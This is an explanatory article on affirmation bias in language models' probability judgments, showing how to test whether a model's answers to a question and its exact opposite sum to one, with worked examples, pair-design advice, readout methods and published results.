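# Affirmation bias in language models' probability judgments about events

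## What affirmation bias is and which rule of probability it breaks

Affirmation bias is the tendency of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to rate an event as more probable because the question asks whether it happens. Suppose a purchasing manager asks a model "Will the supplier have delivered by 1 March?" and gets a probability of 0.65, then asks "Will the supplier not have delivered by 1 March?" in a fresh conversation and gets 0.50. Exactly one of these outcomes must occur, so the two probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.15.

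Suppose the company buys parts elsewhere once the chance of a missed delivery reaches 0.40. The manager subtracts 0.65 from one, gets 0.35, and buys nothing. The colleague, whose figure is 0.50, places the order. Both used their number sensibly, but the wording of the question determined whether the company ordered the parts. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes the same problem in automated pipelines that flag a claim or call in a human when a probability crosses a threshold, where the outcome can depend on whether the designer phrased the question positively or negatively. The problem also matters in model-graded evaluation, in which one language model judges the output or conduct of another. The judge could give a probability above one half both when asked "Is this reply harmful?" and when asked "Is this reply not harmful?"

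### Complement pairs and the excess

Two questions form a complement pair when someone asks them separately and exactly one of them must come out true. Call the two answers p and q. The rule at stake is among the simplest in probability theory: an event and its negation cannot both happen, and one of them must, so their probabilities sum to one. The excess measures the departure from that rule:

E = p + q − 1

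For the supplier, E is 0.15. A positive excess means the two answers together give too much weight to "yes", and a negative excess means they give too little. If a model has affirmation bias, the excess should be positive. The excess doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the true chance of delivery is 0.50, the manager's answer is 0.15 too high and the colleague's is exact. If the true chance is 0.65, the manager's answer is exact and the colleague's is 0.15 too high.

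One pair with a non-zero excess proves little, because many models give slightly different answers when someone repeats the identical question. Li and colleagues measured this variation, called repeat noise, for Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's answers to two identical requests differed by 0.012 on average. Noise of that size would make the sum of each pair's probabilities differ from 1 by about 0.013 in an otherwise perfectly consistent system, but Jev's sums differed from 1 by 0.064.

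How much an error matters also depends on the probability being estimated. Adding 0.04 to a forecast of 0.50 hardly changes it, but adding 0.04 to a forecast of 0.01 makes the event seem five times as likely. Researchers therefore sometimes measure errors in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). The first error is about 0.16 on this scale and the second is about 1.65.

The classic argument against a sum of 1.15 treats probabilities as prices. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the supplier delivers and another pays $1 if it does not. Somebody who trusts the model's numbers would pay 65 cents for the first and 50 cents for the second, spending $1.15 to collect exactly $1 whatever the supplier does. A set of bets that loses in every case is called a Dutch book, and here the guaranteed 15-cent loss equals the excess. If the excess is negative, the loss falls on somebody who sells both tickets. Andrews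 and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, base their test of models on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if it is coherent, meaning that it agrees with the rules of probability.

### How a language model comes to state a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or chat model. In one widely used technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and developers adjust the model towards outputs that earn higher ratings. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, stress that this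 changes the next-token probabilities themselves, which no longer simply match the training text but shift towards whatever earns a higher reward, which may be truthfulness, helpfulness or brevity.

None of this gives the user a direct way to read the chance of a delivery from the model, so the user has to choose a readout, a method of getting a probability from it. The most common is to ask for a number. The model then generates "0.65" token by token, like any other text, and this is called a verbalized probability. The alternative is to ask for "yes" or "no" and look at the probability the model assigns to each as the first word of its reply. If "yes" has 0.52 and "no" has 0.28, with the remainder on other words, rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives "yes" a first-token probability of 0.52/0.80 = 0.65.

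Rescaling makes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to one within a single question, but it doesn't make the two "yes" probabilities in a complement pair sum to one. The model computes its second answer without access to the first, so those two probabilities will sum to one only if training has made them do so.

### Coherence is not calibration

Most tests of a model's probabilities measure calibration rather than coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the events it gives a probability of 0.6 happen. Measuring calibration requires outcomes for many questions, but coherence can be checked without any outcomes by comparing the model's answers with one another.

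A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on one wording of a question and still break the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. Suppose 60 of 100 deliveries arrive on time. The forecaster answers 0.6 each time it is asked "Will it arrive on time?", so its calibration on that question is perfect. Asked "Will it not arrive on time?", it answers 0.5 each time, although only 40 are late. Each pair of answers sums to 1.10, an excess of 0.10, which an examiner who uses only the first wording would miss. Perfect calibration can also be nearly worthless. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes a model that reports its own overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence carries no information about any particular answer.

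The two properties do touch at one point, which makes the excess more useful than it first appears. Let r be the share of events that happen. Averaged over a set of complement pairs,

mean E = (mean p − r) + (mean q − (1 − r))

The first bracket is the average error on one wording, and the second is the average error on the other. The r cancels, so a tester doesn't need to know it. If the mean excess differs from zero, the forecasts in at least one wording are wrong on average, and the tester can establish this before any event has resolved.

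The reverse inference fails. The forecaster could still answer 0.6 to the first wording every time, but answer the second with 0.2 for fifty of the deliveries and 0.6 for the other fifty. If ten of the first fifty and thirty of the second fifty are late, both wordings are perfectly calibrated and the mean excess is zero, even though half the pairs sum to 0.8 and half to 1.2.

Coherence does not guarantee accuracy either. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. This forecast is absurd but coherent. Measuring accuracy requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, usually using the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

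### Four leans that look alike

Several faults can make a model's forecasts look too affirmative. In the table, the true chance that the supplier delivers is 0.60, except in the last row, which concerns a set of questions.

| Lean | Example | Sum of a complement pair |
|---|---|---|
| Towards whatever the question asks about (affirmation bias) | 0.68 for "delivered" and 0.48 for "not delivered" | Above one |
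| Towards the word "yes" | "Yes" to "Will it deliver?" and "yes" to "Do you disagree that it will deliver?" | Above one with first-token probabilities; one if the model writes a number |
| Towards good outcomes (valence tilt) | 0.70 for "delivered" and 0.30 for "not delivered" | One |
| Too high for the base rate | 0.57 on average, on questions of which 45% come true | Unknown until someone asks the opposite questions |

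Questions containing the word "disagree" distinguish the top two rows. A model that favours the proposition in front of it should answer "no" to "Do you disagree that it will deliver?", while a model that favours a particular word will give that word however the question is phrased. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used questions of this kind on legal texts and found a bias towards the word "no" rather than "yes". In English, four of the five models he tested gave more "no" answers even where "no" signalled agreement.

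Valence tilt means rating good outcomes too high and bad ones too low (optimism), or the reverse (pessimism). Pure valence tilt doesn't change the sum of a complement pair, because it adds to one answer as much as it takes from the other. This has caused confusion in *OptimismBench*, where Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. They scored each pair as its sum minus 100, in percentage points, and read a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. In their opening example, a model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most readers would call that optimistic, but its score is −15, which counts as pessimism.

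Forecasts that exceed the base rate, the share of questions in a set whose true answer is yes, drew early attention to affirmation bias but are the weakest evidence of it. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) put 31 questions from a forecasting tournament to twelve models. The average forecast was 57.35%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. They suggested that the models have an equivalent of the human habit of agreeing. But they asked each question in only one direction, so the models may have misjudged these particular events. The gap could also be due to chance. On a rough calculation that treats the 31 outcomes as independent, a calibrated forecaster with that average would see 14 or fewer events happen about one time in ten.

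### What people do with such questions

Acquiescence bias is people's long-documented tendency to agree with a statement, or to answer yes, whatever its content. For example, a respondent may accept "I enjoy parties" and later accept "I do not enjoy parties". Braun cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%. One explanation is that respondents dislike contradicting a questioner who seems to have authority. Another is that people tend to look for reasons to agree first and, to save effort, may stop before they reach the reasons against.

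Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, an account of how an event's description affects its judged probability, found that people's judgments of a hypothesis and its complement sum to about one, as probability theory requires. With three or more rival hypotheses, the judgments sum to more than one. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, suggests that pairs sum to about one because people asked for a number have to divide a 100-point scale between two possibilities, which draws their attention to the one the question left out.

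*The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports exceptions, with some human pairs summing to more than one and others to less. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), reanalysed survey data that show a larger failure. Before the 2020 US election, 553 participants judged how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden each were to win particular states. The sum of the two answers differed from 100% by an average of 25 percentage points, counting differences in either direction.

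So a model that had merely picked up human habits from its training text might lean towards "yes" when asked to agree and still give pairs of probabilities that sum to roughly one. The analogy with surveys is a reason to run the test, but we can't predict the result from it.

### Published results point in both directions

Cho and Koshiyama's scores, read as excesses, range from 4 to 17 percentage points for fourteen of the sixteen models. The scores for the other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are −5 and −8 points.

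The same model can have a positive or negative excess depending on how its probabilities are obtained. Li and colleagues asked whether a given label did or did not apply to a text, which is classification rather than forecasting. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B had a mean excess of +0.054 when it wrote its probabilities and −0.264 when they used first-token probabilities. With first-token probabilities, the model favored "no" on both questions in 196 of 480 pairs.

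Imannezhad and colleagues found almost no violation in OpenAI's GPT-5, whose paired probabilities on the Trump and Biden questions had sums that differed from one by 0.00004 on average. But their set-up made the task easy. The questions about single states came first, and the prompt always retained the seven most recent answers, so it still contained the model's answer about one candidate when the model was asked about the other. In Andrews and Sarkar's baseline test, where every question went to a separate session, all fifteen models were incoherent to some degree, and the worst was about a hundred times as incoherent as the best. Their measure covers larger sets of related events and has no sign, so it does not distinguish too much "yes" from too little.

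A positive excess is therefore common but not universal. The open questions are whether it comes from the act of asking, the word "yes", the readout or the appeal of the outcome, and how much it distorts the forecasts and evaluations that people already get from these models.

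## Writing a question and its exact opposite

An excess counts against a model only if the two questions really are opposites. For any two questions A and B, coherent probabilities satisfy

P(A) + P(B) = 1 + P(both come out true) − P(neither comes out true)

so a badly written pair produces an excess even in a perfectly coherent forecaster. Suppose a model gives a drug trial a 0.5 chance of succeeding, a 0.3 chance of failing and a 0.2 chance of ending without a clear result. Its answers to "Will the trial succeed?" and "Will the trial fail?" should then sum to 0.8. The excess of −0.2 is the question writer's mistake.

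Question writers can easily miss that two questions are not exact opposites. For example, the answer to both "Will the central bank cut its rate by 30 June?" and "Will the rate on 30 June be at or above today's?" is yes if the bank cuts its rate in April and reverses the cut in June.

### Building the pair

Forecasting questions usually have two parts. The title asks the question, and the body gives the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether it resolves (comes out) yes or no. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, stored their questions in this form and showed models both parts. An exact opposite reverses the outcome in both and leaves everything else alone. If the bank's rate is 4.00% when the tester writes the question, the steps are:

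1. Turn the event into something a stranger could look up. "Cut its rate" becomes "the policy rate is below 4.00% at the end of 30 June 2027". The number replaces "today's rate" because a model may be wrong about today's date.
2. Write the deadline, time zone and source once, and paste the same text into both questions.
3. Negate the outcome in the title and change nothing else there.
4. Settle doubtful cases by stating what counts as the fact, not which answer wins. "If the bank publishes no figure for 30 June, its last published rate counts" works in both questions without any change.
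5. List the ways the future could go, including the awkward ones, and write down how each question would resolve. Every future must give exactly one yes.

A shortcut would be to paste in the original question and ask "Will this question resolve no?" Paleka and colleagues considered a similar format for questions that combine two events but decided against it, partly because models might behave differently on such unnatural questions.

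The table applies the last step to several versions of the bank question. Each wording follows the words "Is it true that".

| Version | Wording | Cut to 3.75%, stays there | Never changes | Cut to 3.75%, then back to 4.00% by 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | the rate will be below 4.00% at the end of 30 June? | Yes | No | No |
| Same event, reworded | the rate will be under 4.00% when 30 June ends? | Yes | No | No |
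| Opposite with "not" | the rate will not be below 4.00% at the end of 30 June? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite without "not" | the rate will be 4.00% or higher at the end of 30 June? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty event | the bank will cut its rate by 30 June? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Faulty opposite | the bank will raise its rate by 30 June? | No | No | Yes |

Pairing "below 4.00%" with either of its opposites gives exactly one yes in every column. "Cut" and "raise" are both no if the rate never changes, and both yes if the bank does one and later the other.

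### Where pairs go wrong

The most common mistake is to use an antonym. Survey designers distinguish three ways of reversing a statement such as "people are honest", which Solís Salazar lists as "not honest", "dishonest" and "not dishonest". Only the first is the exact opposite, since somebody may be neither honest nor dishonest. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give good examples to copy in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, where they pair "over half" of the US Senate with "less than or equal to half", and "any person" with "no person". A negation can also leave out some of the outcomes it should cover. "Will the bank cut its rate by some other amount?" is not the opposite of "Will the bank cut its rate by a quarter point?", because the bank may not cut at all.

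A question's title and body can give different deadlines. One question in Paleka and colleagues' data has the title "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its body counts landings up to 31 December 2030. If the opposite were written from the title alone, a first landing in June 2030 would make both questions resolve yes. A model that gives a first landing during 2030 a 3% chance would then show a false excess of 0.03. To prevent such mismatches, the forecasting platform Metaculus includes in its *Question Approval Checklist* a check that the headline makes no stronger or weaker claim than the resolution criteria.

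Default clauses cause the opposite error. Another of Paleka and colleagues' questions is whether Russia will launch a crewed mission to the Moon before 2030, and it resolves no if the public evidence is unclear. If the opposite question included the same clause, unclear evidence would make both questions resolve no.

A question may also become void. A platform may cancel it, or it may depend on a condition that isn't met. For example, "If inflation exceeds 3% in May, will the rate be below 4.00% at the end of June?" has no answer if inflation stays low. The opposite question should keep the condition and negate only what follows it, so that both questions are void in the same cases. The prompt should also tell the model to assume that the question will not be void. Otherwise, a model that assigns a 10% chance to cancellation might correctly give two probabilities that sum to 0.9.

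Vague words cause a different problem. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, from Rethink Priorities, describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would "regularly sell" cultured meat. By late 2021, the meanings of "regularly" and "restaurant" were so unclear that the bet needed an arbiter. A model could read "regularly" strictly in one question and loosely in its opposite, and so break the rule without favouring either answer.

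Negating an event that already contains a negative idea produces a double negative, as in "Will the talks not fail?" Boise State University's *Design Surveys Using Evidence-Based Principles* advises against double negatives because they confuse respondents and can corrupt the data. Li and colleagues renamed the labels in a medical dataset from "yes", "no" and "maybe" to "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid asking whether a label was "not no".

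Finally, some negative questions invite agreement. Taken literally, "Is it not likely that the bank will cut?" asks whether a cut is unlikely, but in ordinary English it asks the listener to agree that a cut is likely. If a model answers "yes" or "0.8", the answer could refer to either a cut or no cut. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) replaced forms such as "Is it incorrect that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?", and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. To avoid this ambiguity, Li and colleagues did not use even "Is the label not X?" and wrote "Is it true that the label is not X?" Every version in a set can begin with "Is it true that", so that only the outcome differs between them.

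### A third question without "not"

A model may give a poor answer to the opposite question because it handles "not" badly. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, sometimes overlooked the word, or understood it but still gave the probability of the original event. A model that makes this mistake answers p to both questions, so its excess is 2p − 1. The mistake, not affirmation bias, produces an excess of +0.8 for an event the model considers 90% likely and −0.8 for one it considers 10% likely.

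Asking about the opposite outcome a second time without the word "not", as in "the rate will be 4.00% or higher", helps show whether the negation causes the excess. If p is the answer to the original question, q₁ the answer to the opposite with "not", and q₂ the answer to the opposite without it, the two excesses are p + q₁ − 1 and p + q₂ − 1, and their difference is q₁ − q₂. The negation is the likely cause if only the version with "not" gives an excess, but it is not the cause if both excesses are equally far from zero.

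Li and colleagues used texts that each had exactly one of three labels, so they could write the opposite of a question about one label in two ways, by asking whether that label did not apply or whether one of the other two did. Coherent answers must average 1/3 for the original question and 2/3 for either version of its opposite, whatever the correct labels are. The first-token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.169 below 2/3 for the version with "not" and 0.232 below for the version without it, so the word "not" was not the main cause of the shortfall.

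Jev's results show why a tester should keep both versions of the opposite question. On average, it rated single labels 0.047 too high, the opposite worded with "not" 0.007 too high, and the opposite worded as "one of the other two" 0.043 too low. The excess was therefore 0.054 with "not" and 0.004 without it. A tester who had asked only the version without "not" would have found almost no excess, because the two errors nearly cancelled out.

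Any change of wording can move a model's answer a little, so a difference between q₁ and q₂ is meaningful only if it exceeds the effect of a harmless rewording. The reworded event in the table measures this effect. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, used this control in testing three small open models on 24 invented situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. The sum of the paired answers differed from one by two to ten times the amount that a rewording with the same meaning changed an answer. When they replaced "the token is blue" with an explicit negation of "the token is red", the inconsistency grew in two models and shrank in the third. Difficulty with negation therefore can't explain all of the inconsistency.

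### Balancing the set

The mean excess depends heavily on which questions are in the set. Jev's was +0.13 on labels to which it gave a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and +0.01 on those where its answer was within 0.1 of zero or one. Jev would therefore have looked almost coherent in a test that used only questions it was nearly certain about. Imel and Qi also tested one of their models, Qwen3-4B, on 48 real claims that fact-checkers had judged, placing each in a simulated discussion. The mean excess was +0.35 on the claims the fact-checkers had supported and +0.02 on those they had refuted.

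Complement pairs always have a base rate of 50% over both wordings, but the questions without "not" could still all concern welcome, likely changes. A pure valence tilt would cancel out of the excess, as it does in any pair, but it would distort each wording's error. And if the model leaned towards "yes" only when the news was good, the set would make that lean look like a general bias.

The tester can separate these features by dividing the questions according to whether "happens" means good or bad news, a change or the status quo, and the likelier or the less likely outcome. That gives eight groups, which should be about equal in size. Valence depends on the choice of event:

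- a regulator approves a vaccine (good news, change)
- a factory closes (bad news, change)
- a ceasefire is still in force (good news, status quo)
- a city still rations water (bad news, status quo)

The bank's rate is a poor choice here, because a cut pleases borrowers and disappoints savers.

The status quo is easier to control for, because the tester can swap which outcome the starting question describes. For half of the events, the starting question describes things staying as they are ("the rate will be 4.00% or higher") and its opposite adds "not". Asking all four versions about every event takes one more question per event than the three-question design and attaches "not" to each outcome equally often.

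Moving a threshold changes the likelihood without changing the subject, since a rate below 3.00% is less likely than a rate below 4.00%. The tester should sort questions into likely and unlikely using past frequencies or market prices, not the tested model's own answers. Those answers vary randomly when a question is repeated, and if they were used for sorting, the ones that came out high by chance would be more likely to land in the "likely" group. That group would then show a positive excess even if the model had no bias.

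News articles mostly report things that happened, and Paleka and colleagues found that questions drawn from them would usually resolve yes. They had a model vary the companies, places and other details in their 221 validated questions, for example by turning a question about Tesla in China into one about Ford in the United States. This produced 4,763 questions with a wider range of outcomes.

### Asking the questions and checking the pairs

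Each question needs its own conversation, with any memory feature switched off. Otherwise the model can get its second answer by subtracting the first from 1, as GPT-5 could in the election test that kept earlier answers in the prompt. Jev was no more consistent when Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about a text in one request, but the same may not be true of a chat model.

The original and opposite questions should run in a single random order, so that a change to the model halfway through the test doesn't affect one wording more than the other. If the model can search the web, the two questions in a pair should also run close together in time, because news that breaks between them could legitimately change the second answer.

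Background information should be identical in both prompts, except for numbers that refer to "this question". Imel and Qi gave their models earlier probability estimates for a claim. When they reversed the claim, they replaced each estimate p with 1 − p and left the factual evidence unchanged. Similarly, "the previous forecast for this question was 0.7" should become "the previous forecast for this question was 0.3" in the opposite prompt. "Traders see a 70% chance of a rate below 4.00%" can stay the same because it names the event.

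A person or model other than the writer should then check every pair, for example by looking for a future in which both questions resolve yes or neither does. Paleka and colleagues used a separate model call to reject pairs whose resolution criteria were not true opposites. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) has a more detailed checklist for a model in this role: the negated version must be grammatical, make clear what it negates, and negate the whole statement, not just part of it.

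Both kinds of checker can miss errors. Fluri and colleagues checked their automatically generated questions by hand but warned that they might have missed some unsound ones. Imel and Qi could verify their 24 invented situations with a program, but acknowledge that some of their negations of real claims also changed the tense or the modality (such as "will" to "may"). "The minister may not resign" is not the opposite of "The minister will resign", since both can be true.

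The tester should remove faulty pairs before the model answers the questions. Someone who looks for faults only in pairs whose probabilities sum to well over 1 will remove the faulty pairs among them but keep those whose probabilities happen to sum to 1.

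## Getting a probability from the model and scoring the pair

Testers commonly use four readouts, and the choice between them can change the sign of a model's excess as well as its size.

### Four readouts

The simplest method is to ask the model to state a probability, called a verbalized probability. Paleka and colleagues asked their models for their best estimate of the probability that a question would resolve yes, as a number between 0 and 1 with nothing else in the reply. In another version, the model reasoned first, and a second model extracted the probability from its text. Both versions work with any chat model because they need only the reply.

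Verbalized probabilities are coarse, however. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*) had the open-weight model Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight values across the dataset, and more than half of its stated confidences were exactly 95%. In a paired test, a model that answers this way will often give 0.95 and 0.05, which sum to exactly 1, and occasionally 0.95 and 0.95, which exceed 1 by 0.90. A few such pairs can then account for most of the mean excess.

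First-token probabilities are finer, but the tester needs the model's log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that don't return them. Where they are available, the tester should add up the probabilities of all tokens that amount to the same word, such as "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front. Li and colleagues did this over the 100 most likely tokens. They also recorded the total probability of "yes" and "no" before rescaling. If that total is low, the model was probably about to write something else, and the rescaled figure reflects only a small part of its prediction. The tester must also switch off any reasoning before the answer, or the first token will belong to the reasoning.

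A first-token probability measures how likely the model is to answer "yes", which can differ from its estimate of the event's chance. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance of an on-time delivery and answers "yes" whenever the chance is above 50%. Its first-token probability for "yes" will be close to 1, which is a poor forecast. For the opposite question, its probability for "yes" will be close to 0, so the two still sum to about 1 and the paired test still works.

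The tester can instead ask for a plain "yes" or "no" many times and calculate the share of "yes" answers. This needs no log-probabilities and lets the model reason before each answer, but a precise estimate is expensive because it takes many samples. With four samples per question, the number Merdjanovska and colleagues used, the share can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to each question in a pair, the sum of the two shares has a standard deviation of 0.35 with four samples per question and 0.07 with a hundred.

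Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a compromise for models that return log-probabilities. The model writes a percentage, and the tester averages over the digits it could have written, weighted by their probabilities. If the tens digit had a 0.7 probability of being 9 and a 0.3 probability of being 8, and the units digit was certain to be 5, the result is 92, even if the model wrote 95. With this method, Qwen3-32B's confidence took at least 630 different values on each of four datasets, compared with at most 12 when the tester used the written percentage.

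Some models, such as Jev, return a probability directly. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes a training method for Jev called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places, so rounding alone can change the sum of a pair's probabilities by up to 0.01.

Native probabilities can be incoherent across separate questions. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, asked Jev and Laya, a small open model of the same kind, to sort texts such as customer requests into broad categories and, separately, into the narrower labels within them. A category's probability should equal the sum of its labels' probabilities. On a scale from 0 (exact agreement) to 1 (maximum disagreement), the average disagreement was between 0.219 and 0.349 for Jev and between 0.424 and 0.689 for Laya, depending on the dataset.

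Researchers do not agree on which readout is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites different studies favouring stated numbers, token probabilities and agreement among samples, and finds that the best readout can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are the same. The readouts can also be only weakly related. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the log-probabilities of the answer tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in the model's stated confidence. Testers should therefore use the same readout as their application and name it whenever they report a result.

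### One model, two signs

Li and colleagues gave the same complement pairs to Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B, using two different readouts for Qwen3.8-27B. They drew 100 items from ChaosNLI, where each item has a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if it makes it definitely false, and "neutral" otherwise. In one item, the premise is that routine screening for substance abuse will require emergency clinicians to feel responsible for the problem, and the hypothesis is that routine screening does nothing for prevention. Of the 100 people who labelled it, 60 chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. Another 60 items came from PubMedQA, where the label is the answer to a research question that passages from a medical study support: yes, no or maybe.

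Each of the 160 items has three possible labels. For each label, the researchers asked whether it was the right one and whether it was not, which gave 480 complement pairs. They sent each question in its own request. For Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning switched off, the two readouts differed only in the closing instruction. One asked for a single word, yes or no, and the researchers took the first-token probabilities. The other asked for a probability for each of the two answers, and the researchers rescaled these to sum to 1.

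To measure repeat noise, they put every question to Jev twice. Let p and p′ be its two answers to a question, and q and q′ its two answers to the opposite. Between the two runs, the sum of the pair changes by

D = (p − p′) + (q − q′)

The noise floor is the average of |D|/√2. Dividing by √2 is necessary because D is the difference between two independent noisy sums, one from each run, and so has √2 times the standard deviation of one sum. If Jev answered 0.62 and then 0.64 to a question, and 0.48 and then 0.47 to its opposite, D would be −0.01 and the pair would contribute 0.007 to the average. The floor was 0.013 for Jev. It was 0.006 for Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities, which were measured again for 20 items. The formula is exact if the noise has a normal distribution and approximate for rounded answers like Jev's.

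The results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, were:

| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first-token | Qwen3.8-27B, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute excess | 0.064 (0.055 to 0.072) | 0.293 (0.270 to 0.316) | 0.122 (0.098 to 0.148) |
| Mean excess | +0.054 (0.045 to 0.063) | −0.264 (−0.291 to −0.238) | +0.054 (0.029 to 0.081) |
| Pairs that miss a sum of 1 by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
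| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

So on identical questions Qwen3.8-27B leans clearly towards "no" with one readout and clearly towards "yes" with the other.

Qwen3.8-27B's verbalized excess matches Jev's but has a different source. Jev mostly overrated single labels, whereas Qwen3.8-27B mostly overrated statements of the form "the label is not X". Its stated numbers for those statements were 0.046 above the 2/3 that coherence requires on average, while its numbers for single labels were only 0.009 above the required 1/3. The stated numbers were coarse, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70.1% of them. That explains why fewer pairs were off by more than 0.1 than with Jev, although the mean absolute excess was almost twice as large.

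The first-token shortfall was worst for "entailment". Asked whether that label applied, the model gave an average of 0.11. Asked whether it did not apply, it gave only 0.42. Li and colleagues looked for innocent explanations and found none that worked:

- "Yes" and "no" together held a median of 0.968 of the probability before rescaling, and dropping the pairs in which either question's total was under 0.8 barely changed the result.
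- Removing "contradiction" and "negative", whose negations are in effect double negatives, raised the mean absolute excess from 0.293 to 0.385.
- On the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen3.8-27B gave similar answers to the original question, the mean absolute excess was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen3.8-27B, so Jev was not more coherent merely because its answers were more extreme.

All of these items concern the labels of texts, not future events. The evidence for each label is in the prompt, whereas no document can establish whether a supplier will deliver next March. The figures may therefore not apply to forecasts. They also vary between the two datasets, with Jev's mean absolute excess at 0.080 on ChaosNLI and 0.036 on PubMedQA. The study covers only one chat model and did not include a harmless rewording as a control. Jev's answers to the two wordings of the opposite question, with and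 without "not", differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as the sums of its pairs differed from 1. Some of the violation may therefore be a general sensitivity to wording.

### What the simple scores miss

The mean excess is the natural score for affirmation bias because it keeps the direction of the error, but positive and negative excesses cancel. The mean absolute excess avoids this cancellation but loses the direction, so a tester needs both. For Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities, the mean excess was 0.054 and the mean absolute excess was 0.122, which shows that the model was erratic as well as biased.

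Noise inflates the absolute excess because a random error in either direction counts as positive. With enough questions, the confidence interval will exclude zero even if the model's only error is repeat noise. The absolute excess should therefore be compared with the noise floor rather than with zero.

Both averages also depend on how extreme the answers are. Since no answer can exceed 1, a positive excess cannot exceed the smaller of the two answers. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.04 can show an excess of at most 0.04, however strong its bias. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests a related rule of probability, kept only items with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 because models would otherwise pass trivially.

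Another score is the share of pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5. This share is 6.7% for Jev, 41.7% for Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities and 11.9% for its stated numbers. The score is easy to explain, because each such pair amounts to accepting or rejecting both a statement and its negation. But a pair of 0.51 and 0.51 counts the same as a pair of 0.95 and 0.95, and a pair of 0.95 and 0.45 doesn't count at all, although its excess is 0.40. The purchasing manager's pair of 0.65 and 0.50 wouldn't count either, although it led to opposite decisions because the company acts at a 0.40 chance of a missed delivery. If the application has a threshold, the tester should count the pairs in which 1 − p and q, the two estimates of a missed delivery, fall on different sides of it.

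### The arbitrage measure

None of these scores gives extra weight to errors about rare events. Paleka and colleagues wanted a score that does, so they based theirs on the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model.

The model's answers serve as the opening prices of a market maker who lets a trader move them. Moving the price of a statement from x to y earns the trader ln(y/x) if the statement is true and ln((1−y)/(1−x)) if it is false, where a negative figure is a loss. The trader moves the price of the event from p to some value r, and the price of the opposite from q to 1 − r, so that the new prices sum to 1. The total profit is

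- ln(r/p) + ln(r/(1−q)) if the event happens
- ln((1−r)/(1−p)) + ln((1−r)/q) if it does not

Raising r increases the profit if the event happens and reduces it if the event does not. The guaranteed profit is therefore greatest where the two are equal, which is where

r/(1−r) = √( p(1−q) / ((1−p)q) )

Putting this r back into either line gives the arbitrage measure:

V = −2 ln( √(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q) )

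V is zero if p + q = 1 and positive otherwise. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as failing if V is 0.01 or more. They chose this threshold to match answers of about 0.5 and 0.6, which sum to 1.10.

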